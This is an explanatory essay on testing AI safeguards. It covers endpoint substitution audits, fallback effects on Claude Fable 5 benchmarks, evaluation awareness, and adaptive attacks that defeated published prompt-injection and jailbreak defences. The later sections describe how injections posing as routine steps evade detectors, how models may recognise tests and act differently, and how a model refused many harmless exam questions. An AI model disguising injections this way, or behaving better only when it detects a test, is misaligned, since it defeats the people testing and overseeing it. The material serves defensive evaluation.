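Records show only what the tester asked for, so the tester has to compare the output of two endpoints to find out whether they run the same model. A model with a temperature above zero can give different replies to the same question, so two different replies don't prove that the models differ. The tester needs many replies from each endpoint and a two-sample test, a statistical method for judging whether two sets of replies came from the same source.

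Gao and colleagues send the same prompts several times to a trusted reference copy and to the endpoint under test. They then measure the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same character. From this they calculate

D = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the endpoint) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

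Suppose that, on average, two replies from the reference agree at 60 positions, two from the endpoint agree at 64, and one from each agree at 55. Then D = 60 + 64 − 110 = 14. If the reference and the endpoint ran the same model, all three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

D could still reach 14 by luck even if the models are the same. To check this, the tester can pool all the replies, divide them at random into two groups and recalculate D, and do this 1,000 times. If fewer than ten of these random divisions give a value of 14 or more, luck is an unlikely explanation, and the tester rejects the idea that the models are the same.

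In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, this test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It usually detected a little further training, even on unrelated material. It always detected a swap to a completely different model, except for some swaps within Meta's Llama family.

### Eleven of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024 the team applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that offered four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Meta publishes these models for anyone to download, so the researchers could run their own reference copies, one at full precision and one at a slightly lower, commonly used precision. They failed an endpoint only if it differed from both. Eleven of the 31 failed, including all of Perplexity's. All the endpoints from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed.

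Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model from OpenAI, was. The test does not show why an endpoint differs, and a careless setting can produce the same result as a deliberate change to save money. The other 20 endpoints passed but may still have been altered, since the rule for passing was lenient and the test misses some alterations even under good conditions.

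Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication. The team's release of its code and a million replies is more reassuring than the disclosure, because it lets sceptics repeat the comparison.

The method is weaker for closed models such as Claude or GPT, because only the developer has a reference copy. A tester can compare a reseller's endpoint with the developer's own. *KBF* (2026), which uses the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint, did this with 16 endpoints. It detected all 155 substitutions it tried and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons without a substitution, though a method with a 17% false-alarm rate would still pass all 16 about one time in twenty. This comparison also cannot show that the developer's endpoint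 runs the system the developer tested before launch.

### Changed behaviour and lost capability

The tester can also compare an endpoint's current behavior with its past behavior. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's models. GPT-4 became much worse at determining whether a number was prime, and many people took this as proof that OpenAI had quietly made its product worse.

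Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected that the test had used only prime numbers. The March version nearly always said a number was prime and the June version nearly always said it was not, so the score fell sharply even though neither version could do the task. The June version had also started to put formatting marks around its code, and the study counted such code as not directly executable even if it was otherwise correct. The study showed that the model had changed, but not that it had become less capable.

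Gao and colleagues also found that the distance between endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference between their scores on a programming test. An alarm from a two-sample test is therefore a reason to pause and investigate. If it comes in the middle of a jailbreak test, the tester should report the attacks before and after the change separately, and should not assume that the safeguards have become weaker or stronger.

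Such monitoring has become cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities that some endpoints report along with each word. It needs only one token (a word or part of a word) per request and can detect a single step of extra training. Most endpoints do not report these probabilities, so Chauvin and colleagues (2026) use only the text. They look for prompts where two words are almost tied as the most likely first word of the response. With the temperature at zero, the model should always pick the same word, but at a near-tie rounding errors can change which word it picks, so both appear over repeated requests. Even a small change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing.

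The team checked 53 endpoints this way every day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, newer model. A customer who hadn't read the log would have kept using the old name without noticing. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year at the prices of these endpoints, most of which were cheap.

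### Partial substitution

A dishonest provider could answer only some requests, say one in ten, with a cheaper model, or it could recognise the auditor and send only the auditor's requests to the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls the first trick randomised substitution and the second benchmark evasion. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that strange-looking audit questions make benchmark evasion easy, and proposes using prompts that resemble normal traffic.

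Honest providers make partial substitution harder to spot, because they also change settings without saying so. *API-TAIL* (2026), by a company called TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two. A changed setting shifts all the replies a little, whereas a substitute model produces individual replies that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and proceeds as follows:

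1. Measure how surprising each reply is to the advertised model, compared with what that model would typically write.
2. Find the single temperature at which the replies are, on average, no more surprising than expected. This absorbs most of the effect of honest settings.
3. Count the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.
4. Raise the alarm if there are more of them than 16 to 19 honest configurations of the same model would normally produce.

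On 26 honest commercial endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting a provider that replaced one reply in ten, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents. When the company ran Gao and colleagues' test and the rank-based test under the same conditions, neither detected anything. The company adapted those rival methods itself, so an independent comparison would be useful.

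In one combination, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer with ordinary user settings. API-TAIL never detected the substitute when it supplied one reply in ten, and detected it only 7% of the time when it supplied one in four. The method also needs a downloadable copy of the advertised model, so it cannot check Claude or GPT. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a method that also works with closed models and tries to estimate what share of the replies came from a substitute.

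### What the tests of Claude Fable 5 measured

With Claude Fable 5, the developer openly did the switching itself. Several organisations tried to measure the model before the suspension in June 2026, and their results depended heavily on how they treated the requests that its classifiers flagged.

Anthropic had announced that the older Claude Opus 4.8 would handle requests related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a competitor, and that users would see a notice. Anthropic's own apps made this switch automatically. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that the API, which most evaluators used, refused flagged requests unless the customer had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded switches only in a separate log, so an evaluator who read only the answers could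 not tell which model had written them.

Vals AI, a company that tests models on practical and academic tasks, found that Fable 5 refused many questions, especially on biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore ran the tests with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the combination scored 93.18%. The Batch reports that when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.

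The two figures differ only because Opus 4.8 correctly answered some questions that Fable 5 refused, so those questions must make up 37.62% of the test. The combination of the two models got 6.82% of all the questions wrong, so Opus 4.8 got at most that share wrong. Fable 5 therefore refused between about 38% and 44% of the questions and got at least 89% of the others right.

| What the tester counts | Result on GPQA Diamond | The question it answers |
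|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from either model | 93.18% | How often does a customer with fallback get a correct answer? |
| Correct answers from Fable 5, with refusals as failures | 55.56% | How often does a customer without fallback get a correct answer? |
| Correct answers as a share of the questions Fable 5 attempted | 89% to 100% (calculated from the two figures above) | How good is Fable 5 on the questions it may answer? |
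| Correct answers with the classifiers off | No independent figure | How capable is the model behind the safeguards? |

The 55.56% score is a very poor measure of the model's knowledge. The 93.18% score doesn't measure it either, because Opus 4.8 earned about two-fifths of those points. The score on attempted questions is fairer to Fable 5, but it leaves out most of the biology and chemistry questions, so it isn't comparable with another model's score on the full set. An attacker's likely gain from a jailbreak depends on the figure in the last row, which outsiders could not measure because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public.

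The share of refusals is the most useful number for someone testing the safeguards. Refusing nearly two in five of these questions is a real burden on harmless users, because they were exam questions and not attacks. Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, recorded fallback in about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. These figures are compatible because the classifiers will rarely interrupt a customer who uses Fable 5 to write software but may interrupt a biologist all day.

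Fallback can also mislead in the other direction. If an attacker sends Fable 5 a forbidden request and Opus 4.8 gives a harmful answer, the product has produced harmful output, but the attacker has not jailbroken Fable 5, the stronger model. Anthropic made this point about some of the alleged jailbreaks that circulated after the launch. To settle such a dispute, a tester needs to know which model wrote each reply.

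An average across many subjects can hide a large problem in one of them. When refusals counted as failures, Vals AI's overall index for Fable 5 fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both scores for several tests of the next version. On SRE Bench, other models had helped with 195 of the 262 tasks, and the score fell from 22.90% to 10.69% without them, so more than half of the apparent success involved other models.

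Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 worked on alone, 17.6% on tasks that Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that Opus 4.8 took over about 15% of the tasks, but Agents' Last Exam also reported that Fable 5 refused about 35%. The discrepancy may have a simple explanation, such as a different way of counting, but readers would need the number of tasks in each group to find it.

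### The same name on a different date

Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier but the same name. Mercor, a company with its own benchmarks for AI models, ran its programming test on both versions. The score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on tasks that involve finding a fault from a running system's records, but only from 61.33% to 59.33% on tasks that involve connecting pieces of software. The score on a separate test of office work hardly changed. This fits Anthropic's admission that the new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests. Anyone who cited the June programming score in August would have been describing the earlier version.

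The documentation can also change. Anthropic revised the model's system card after changing a safeguard covering work on developing advanced language models so that it also triggers a fallback. The company listed the changes, which is good practice. A tester should still save a dated copy of the document containing the claim, because it might later be impossible to reconstruct what the vendor promised on the day of the test.

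### Why one tester kept its questions back

ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. It keeps some of its puzzles secret and sends them only to companies that agree not to store them, but Anthropic required every customer of its most capable models to let it keep all requests and replies for 30 days to help it detect new jailbreaks.

Anthropic promised not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. ARC Prize was still reasonable to be cautious, because it cannot check these promises from outside. It admits that even its normal procedure may leak a little over time, so it watches the gap between scores on public and secret puzzles for signs of leakage. But its decision left the public without an independent result for a model that Anthropic was advertising as its most capable.

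People who test safeguards face a worse version of this dilemma, because the vendor stores their attacks to learn from them. They can't avoid this entirely, but they can hold some attacks back and use old ones to test the scoring.

### Volkswagen's two sets of behaviour

In the examples so far, the tester received the wrong system or a mixture of systems. Volkswagen's test cars were the same models it sold to customers, but their software recognised the official test and lowered emissions while it ran.

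For US approval, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. This makes results comparable, but it also makes the test easy to recognise, because the speeds are known in advance and the steering wheel hardly moves. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect such signs and run the emission controls fully only during a test. On the road, the software reduced the controls, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

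A small team at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group. The team rented or borrowed three diesel cars in California: a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They put a portable emissions analyser in the back of each car, connected it to the exhaust pipe and drove through cities, along motorways and into the hills. They also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

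Both Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, although they had met the limit on rollers in the laboratory of California's air regulator. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road. Its result made the Volkswagens' results much more convincing, because it showed that a diesel car could meet the limit outside the laboratory and that the portable instruments were not simply reading too high.

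The team published its findings in 2014 and rightly did not accuse anyone of cheating, since a broken part or an unusually hard route could also have explained the figures. Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested the updated cars, found that emissions were still too high, and kept asking questions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

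In response, the European Union has since 2017 required new car models to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as the laboratory test. The road test is harder to cheat, but cheating is still possible because the rules specify what counts as a valid drive. The laboratory test remains useful for comparing cars under identical conditions.

AI testers can take a method from the case as well as a warning. The researchers measured the same cars in two settings and compared the results, without needing to see the software.

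### Can AI models tell that they are in a test?

A language model may learn during training to recognise a test from signs such as an artificial story or a question with four lettered answers, even if nobody programs it to. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness and have measured it in three ways.

The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell a test from real use is to ask it, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) does with transcripts of conversations. The paper describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, on which the best of nine leading models scored an AUROC of 0.83, or 0.95 for transcripts in which an AI agent carried out a task. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.83 means that, given one test and one real conversation, the model has an 83% chance of rating the test as more test-like. The higher score for agents is a problem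 for the closed networks that the previous section recommended.

A second approach is to read a model's written reasoning and count remarks about being tested. The count depends heavily on the scoring rules. *Value Leakage* (2026) counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and comments about being in a sandbox, as well as confident remarks, so a stricter guide would give a lower figure for the same text. Any such figure is also a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to EvalDetectBench, models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, yet they do not obviously behave as though they were unaware of being tested.

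Researchers can examine the internal activity of a downloadable model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of six models. In every model, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary prompts with a score above 0.7. The paper also notes that AI companies report evaluation awareness with different measures, which may not agree. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) makes a similar objection in its title.

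None of these measurements shows that a model behaves better when it notices a test. Volkswagen's software had to detect the test and then change the engine's behaviour, and these studies mostly concern detection. EvalDetectBench explicitly leaves out whether models consider, unprompted, that they might be being tested and act on their conclusion, because researchers are only starting to learn how to measure that. The probe may also have detected something other than awareness, such as a difference in formatting between exam questions and ordinary messages.

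To find out how evaluation awareness affects behaviour, Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem altered the internal activity of downloadable models to make them more or less inclined to treat a situation as a test (*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, 2025). This changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. A model that treats a situation as a test may behave especially well, or it may help with something harmful because nothing seems to be at stake. Testers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that a product always behaves worse in real use than in tests.

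How much this matters depends on the claim. A filter that scores each message by its content is unlikely to treat a tester's attack differently from a criminal's, unless the vendor trained it on that attack. It matters much more for claims about what an agent does when it believes nobody is watching.

### Making the test resemble real use

The most obvious remedy is to make the tasks and the files in the closed network realistic. A tester can write prompts with the typing errors and missing details of real requests, and avoid stories in which the temptation is too convenient. For style, a safeguard tester could draw on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations that supplied some of API-TAIL's prompts. The tester can then check the result by mixing the new tasks with real conversations and asking a model to pick out the tests. If the model does hardly better than chance,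 the tasks are reasonably convincing to it, although a stronger model might still recognize them as tests.

Matched pairs come closest to what the West Virginia team did. The tester writes each request twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without, keeps everything else as similar as possible and sends both versions in random order. Suppose that in 200 such pairs a model refuses only the test-like version 18 times, refuses only the ordinary version four times and treats both alike in the rest. If the signs made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 0.5% of the time. The wording alone might still explain the difference, so the tester should add control pairs that differ in wording just as much but contain no signs of a test. Finding no difference could also mean that the model recognised both versions as tests.

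These methods disguise the request but not who sends it. A vendor that knows which accounts belong to evaluators could give them stricter safeguards, deliberately or because its monitoring flags them. Unannounced accounts guard against this. The GAO's investigators used them for their secret test of four chatbots, and Zhang and colleagues did not contact the shadow services during their audit because a warning could have changed the endpoints' behaviour. A tester who already has an official account can also open an ordinary one, send both the same harmless prompts and run a two-sample test on the replies. To check the safeguards, the tester should compare how often each account gets a refusal or a fallback. These checks take little effort, though nothing published suggests that a leading AI developer has treated evaluators' accounts differently.

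A random sample of real use is the closest thing to a road test. It contains no artificial tasks that the system could recognise as a test, and it shows how often the safeguards block harmless users. Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions came from such data, and no outsider could have produced it from test questions. But real conversations are private and usually held by the vendor, so an outsider needs either embedded access or users who agree to share their own. Serious attacks are also rare in ordinary traffic, and monitoring may have missed the ones that succeeded. A sample of real use can therefore show whether test results are typical of what customers experience, but it cannot replace test attacks.

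## Choosing attacks strong enough for the defence

The quickest way to test a defence is to send it every attack on a published list. Such a static test set takes few resources to run, and every product faces the same attacks. But if the attacks fail, the tester can't tell whether the defence is strong, the attacks are weak or the vendor has trained its safeguards on the same list.

Adaptive attacks remove some of this doubt. Image recognition researchers learned how to design them after many defences that looked strong had failed, much as chip testers did with Rowhammer. Researchers building defences for language models have since repeated several of the same mistakes.

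### Defences that hid the attacker's signal

An image-recognition model takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat". An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model returns the wrong label.

An attacker who has a copy of the model does not need to guess which pixels to change. They can calculate the gradient, which shows for every pixel whether making it slightly brighter or darker would make the model's answer worse. They then repeat one step hundreds or thousands of times:

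new picture = limit(picture + a × sign(gradient)),

where a is a small step size, sign(gradient) is +1 or −1 for each pixel, and the limit function undoes any change beyond an agreed maximum. In most of the tests below, the maximum was about 3% of the full range of brightness. A model with no defence then gets almost every picture wrong.

By 2018 many researchers had published defences that this attack could not beat. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven of the nine had only made the gradient useless to the attack. Altered pictures that fooled the model still existed, but the attack could no longer find them.

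One of these defences, thermometer encoding, replaced the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Because the code changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient. In its designers' tests, the model still recognised 50% of the altered pictures. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when they ran the model but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient, and their attack reduced accuracy to zero.

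Another defence resized each picture at random and added a random border, so a gradient computed for one arrangement was wrong for the next. Its designers dismissed an attack that covered many more arrangements as "computationally impossible", but averaging the gradient over a sample of arrangements reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

The PixelDefend defence cleaned each picture with such a long calculation that the gradient vanished before reaching the pixels. The researchers again used an approximation, and accuracy fell from 46% to 9%. They completely defeated six of the seven defences, and their attack on the seventh worked 45% of the time.

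Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of a faulty attack. An attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, because they could replace it with a different one. An attacker who can see inside the model should also do at least as well as one who can't. This check failed for a version of thermometer encoding with extra training. The designers' full-access attack left accuracy at 80%, while pictures prepared on a different model reduced it to 67%. The designers could have noticed from their own results that the full-access attack was not working properly.

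### Thirteen more defences

In 2017 almost no paper that proposed a defence tested it with an adaptive attack. A third did so in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 of the newer defences, taken from three leading conferences, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Nearly all the designers had tried to break their own defences but had stopped too early. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so their result does not estimate how often published defences fail.

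The designers' attack was often too complicated. One defence checked whether a picture's label stayed the same after random noise was added, and how many steps an attacker would need to change the label. The designers tested it with an attack that pursued four goals at once, so it was hard to tell which goal was limiting the attack. Tramèr and colleagues made an altered picture that the model labelled wrongly with great confidence, then moved it back towards the original, using repeated halving to find a distance at which it passed both checks. On a standard set of small pictures, accuracy fell to zero and the defence detected none of the attacks.

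Another defence used a separate detector for each label and rejected a picture if the detector for the predicted label was not confident. The researchers expected it to withstand attack, because its designers seemed to have done everything right. Then they noticed that the designers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors, although an attacker needs to fool only one. When the researchers targeted one wrong label at a time and kept the best result, accuracy fell from 55% to 37% in one version of the defence and from 30% to 11% in another.

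The researchers stopped there and gave reasons for thinking that they were near the limit of how far an attack could lower accuracy. The defence was simple and had no obvious component that would block the gradient, and doubling the number of steps and restarting the attack ten times lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point. A tester who reports that a defence held should be able to give similar reasons.

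Tramèr and colleagues warn against reusing their attacks as templates, because someone can always build a weak defence that stops any particular attack. Testing with old attacks, including old adaptive ones, is therefore only a sanity check. They make the same point about automated tools. The best one at the time had been run on four of the defences they attacked, and it only partly broke two of them, which their own attacks broke completely.

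### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that the field forgot all this when it moved to language models. Researchers tested most new defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with either a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose automated attack with a small budget. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich, retested 12 of these defences. The paper came out in October 2025 and later appeared at USENIX Security 2026.

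All their attacks work in the same loop. The attacker proposes a piece of text, scores how close it came to success, keeps the best attempts and revises them. The team used four versions of this loop:

- Gradient attacks adapt the method from image recognition. They are unreliable for text, because no word is "slightly brighter" than another, and the team used them against only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to attack. The model sees the target's reply and a score, and gets five tries per session. The team ran 32 sessions for each case and adjusted the model so that it more often wrote what had worked.
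- Search uses a language model to write variations on the most promising earlier attempts, while a second model grades them from one to ten. Each search could send the target up to 800 queries.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with 40 challenges and US$20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people joined.

None of these methods was fundamentally new. The team chose whichever it thought most likely to work against a given defence, and adjusted it.

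Eight of the 12 defences protect AI agents from prompt injection. The team tested these in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles messages, files and travel bookings while some of the text it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The table shows results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, because the defence there, MetaSecAlign, is itself a model.

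| Defence | How it works | Success of static attacks | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a detector | 26% | 94% | 72% |
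| Protect AI | Screens text with a detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a detector | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% (its designers' figure) | 96% | 73% |

The other four defences did no better. RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, let 98% of the adaptive jailbreaks through. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, failed every time, and so did StruQ, which trains one against prompt injection. Data Sentinel gives a second model a simple task and checks whether the outside text stops it from completing that task. Attackers evaded this check every time and made the main model do a different task about as well as they could have with no defence. The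 original papers for most of the 12 defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's task as a routine step that the agent had to finish before it could help the user. Prompt Sandwiching, which reminds the agent of the user's request, does little to stop this. Detectors also have difficulty catching these injections because they look like ordinary office rules, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also block many genuine rules.

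Nasr and colleagues also measured how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. The defence they tested, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions anyway, they probably came from instructions in the outside text. Against agents built on Meta's Llama 3.3, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this method and 95% of the time with the full details. A vendor may therefore gain some protection by keeping a design secret, but the gain was small in this case.

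The most useful comparison for a tester may be with the undefended model. None of the static attacks succeeded against undefended GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, while adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. Someone could have put a useless filter in front of this model, run the static test and truthfully reported that no attacks got through.

### People against automated search

The automated search and the human participants both attempted 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and at least one participant succeeded on every one. This is good evidence that the search missed weaknesses that people could find, but it doesn't show that a person is a better attacker than a program, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had a single run. If each person had a 20% chance of breaking a scenario, 20 people working independently would all fail only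 about 1% of the time.

Individual participants' results were much closer to the search's. Of the three who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. Nasr and colleagues think the search would also improve a lot with several independent runs.

The competition also shows why the share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a defence. In one challenge against an agent that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with the PromptGuard detector. The detector presumably did not cause the increase. Some participants kept resubmitting a method that already worked, because shorter attacks earned more points, and the people attacking each version may have put in different amounts of effort. Whether anyone broke the scenario and how much work it took are more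 informative than the percentage.

### Which defences held up better

Two of the nine image defences in the 2018 study did not rely on hidden gradients, and both used adversarial training. The better one, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, generates new attacks against the model at every stage of training and teaches it to label the altered pictures correctly. Under attack, the model still labelled 47% of altered pictures correctly, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its designers' claims. The model was not secure, since it got more than half of those pictures wrong, but its designers had reported its strength accurately because they had tested it against strong attacks.

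MetaSecAlign, StruQ and Circuit Breakers also train a model on attacks, and all three failed. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to training on attacks prepared in advance. The model learned to resist those attacks but not stronger ones that an attacker could find later. In Mądry's method, the attacks improve along with the model.

Randomised smoothing, another image defence, labels many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. A mathematical proof guarantees that no alteration below a certain size can change the result. This guarantee does not depend on the tester's skill. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the guaranteed size is typically smaller than changes people would fail to notice, and that the method needs much more computing. It also finds that adversarial training works poorly for large models, protects only against the type of attack used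 in training and makes the model less accurate on ordinary pictures.

PIGuard was the most resistant detector, letting through 71% of adaptive attacks while the others let through at least 90%. But the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without it, a loss of nearly half its useful work. The Protect AI detector reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks, so a detector can block a lot of useful work without providing much protection. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were adjusted to block only a tolerable number of harmless texts.

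The tests did not cover designs in which the agent decides on all its actions before it reads any outside text. An injected instruction then arrives too late to add an action, so the attack would have failed in most of the test scenarios. Removing the attacker's route in this way seems a much better basis for a security claim than a detector's record against known attacks. However, these designs suit only tasks that an agent can plan in advance, which rules out tasks where it has to read an email to find out what to do next.

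Five members of the team had also helped design one of these systems, CaMeL, so somebody else should test it. A fair test would include many tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. It would also cover harm an attacker could do without adding an action, for example by changing the facts in a document the agent summarises.

### From a known attack to a strong one

These studies suggest a procedure that works for both the invented filter and a picture model. The tester first studies the defence's documentation and, if possible, its code, to find out what each part is supposed to catch and whether defeating one part would be enough. Tramèr and colleagues often found that a complicated defence depended on only one or two of its components. If the code is secret, the tester can still learn a good deal from which harmless messages the filter blocks.

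Next, the tester should run the planned attacks with the defence switched off. Suppose 50 of the filter company's 1,000 attacks work on the chatbot without the filter, and 10 work with it. The filter then stopped 40 of the 50 attacks that would have succeeded, or 80%, and the chatbot itself refused the other 950. The advertised 99% also counts those 950 refusals as attacks the filter stopped. If the vendor will not switch the filter off, the tester can use a similar model without safeguards, but the comparison is less exact.

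The tester then tunes the attack. When it fails, they need to find out why before drawing conclusions about the defence, and this is much easier with a simple attack. Tramèr and colleagues started as simply as possible and added a component only when the simpler version had failed. The tester should tune on one set of forbidden requests and measure on another, because an attack tuned to ten requests may not work on an eleventh. If the vendor changes the filter in the meantime, the tester has to start tuning again.

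Several methods are usually better than one, provided the tester combines the results case by case. Suppose an automated search gets 60 of 100 forbidden requests past a filter, and a group of people get 50 past it. Reporting only the stronger method would suggest the filter blocks 40 requests. But if 90 get through by at least one method, the filter blocks only ten against both. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting this way because a real attacker would use whichever method worked.

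A person should also review the attacks scored as successes. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the automated attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence.

### Fixing the budget and the stopping rule

A tester who hopes to publish a break has a reason to keep going until they find one, and a tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to stop early. Either could report the result honestly and still mislead readers. Both should therefore write down the budget before they start, including:

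- the number of people, their experience and the hours each will spend;
- the number of queries and the amount of money for computing;
- what the attackers know about the defence and which feedback they get;
- whether they may use attacks they already have;
- when they will stop.

The tester usually stops working on a case when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. If an attack succeeds, the tester records the effort it took. Otherwise, they record that success would take more than the budget. They may continue, but should report the extra work separately so that readers can see what the original plan would have found.

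An estimate of how many queries an attack typically takes has to include the unsuccessful cases. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 47% of cases, and the successful cases took a median of 73.5 queries. In the other 53%, 800 queries were not enough, so the median over all cases is more than 800.

How the tester divides the query budget also matters. Most of the searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so four fresh starts of 200 queries each might have found more than a single run of 800. A comparison of two products should divide the budget the same way for both.

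Results are clearest when they give the success rate at several levels of effort, because a single percentage would hide that the better defence can depend on how long an attacker persists. For example, attackers might get past filter A in 20% of cases after ten queries and 30% after 800, and past filter B in 5% of cases after ten queries and 80% after 800. Filter B is then better against attackers who give up quickly, but much worse against those who persist.

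The number of queries an attacker needs can also reveal a modest benefit that the final success rate misses. Adaptive search succeeded against Llama 3.3 in 100% of cases and against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training, in 96%. The extra training also raised the median number of queries in successful cases from 14 to 37, although 37 is still very few for an automated attack.

### Measuring safeguards in expert hours

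If testers eventually break every product, the success rate is 100% for all of them, and testers can't use it to tell which is better. The UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) instead reports how long an expert took to find one. A jailbreak counted only if the forbidden information it extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would provide.

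The report compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the older one's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long. The institute says safeguards improved because companies added layers, such as further training and classifiers that monitor conversations, and worked harder at finding and fixing jailbreaks.

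In data from a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. The institute suggests that a more capable model can be easier to attack, for instance if it understands a code or language that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

The protection also varied widely. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk by Xander Davies, head of the institute's red team (the staff who play the attackers), describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Models that anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone reporting a jailbreak time therefore needs to state the kind of harm, the model and how the attacker reached it.

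Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". The 40-fold figure compares a ten-minute break, which used a public attack the team already knew, with a seven-hour break that required a new one. If nobody had published the first attack, the older model might have looked much stronger with the same safeguards. The time also depends on who is attacking. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours, while its own experts presumably get faster with practice, which would make newer models look weaker than they are.

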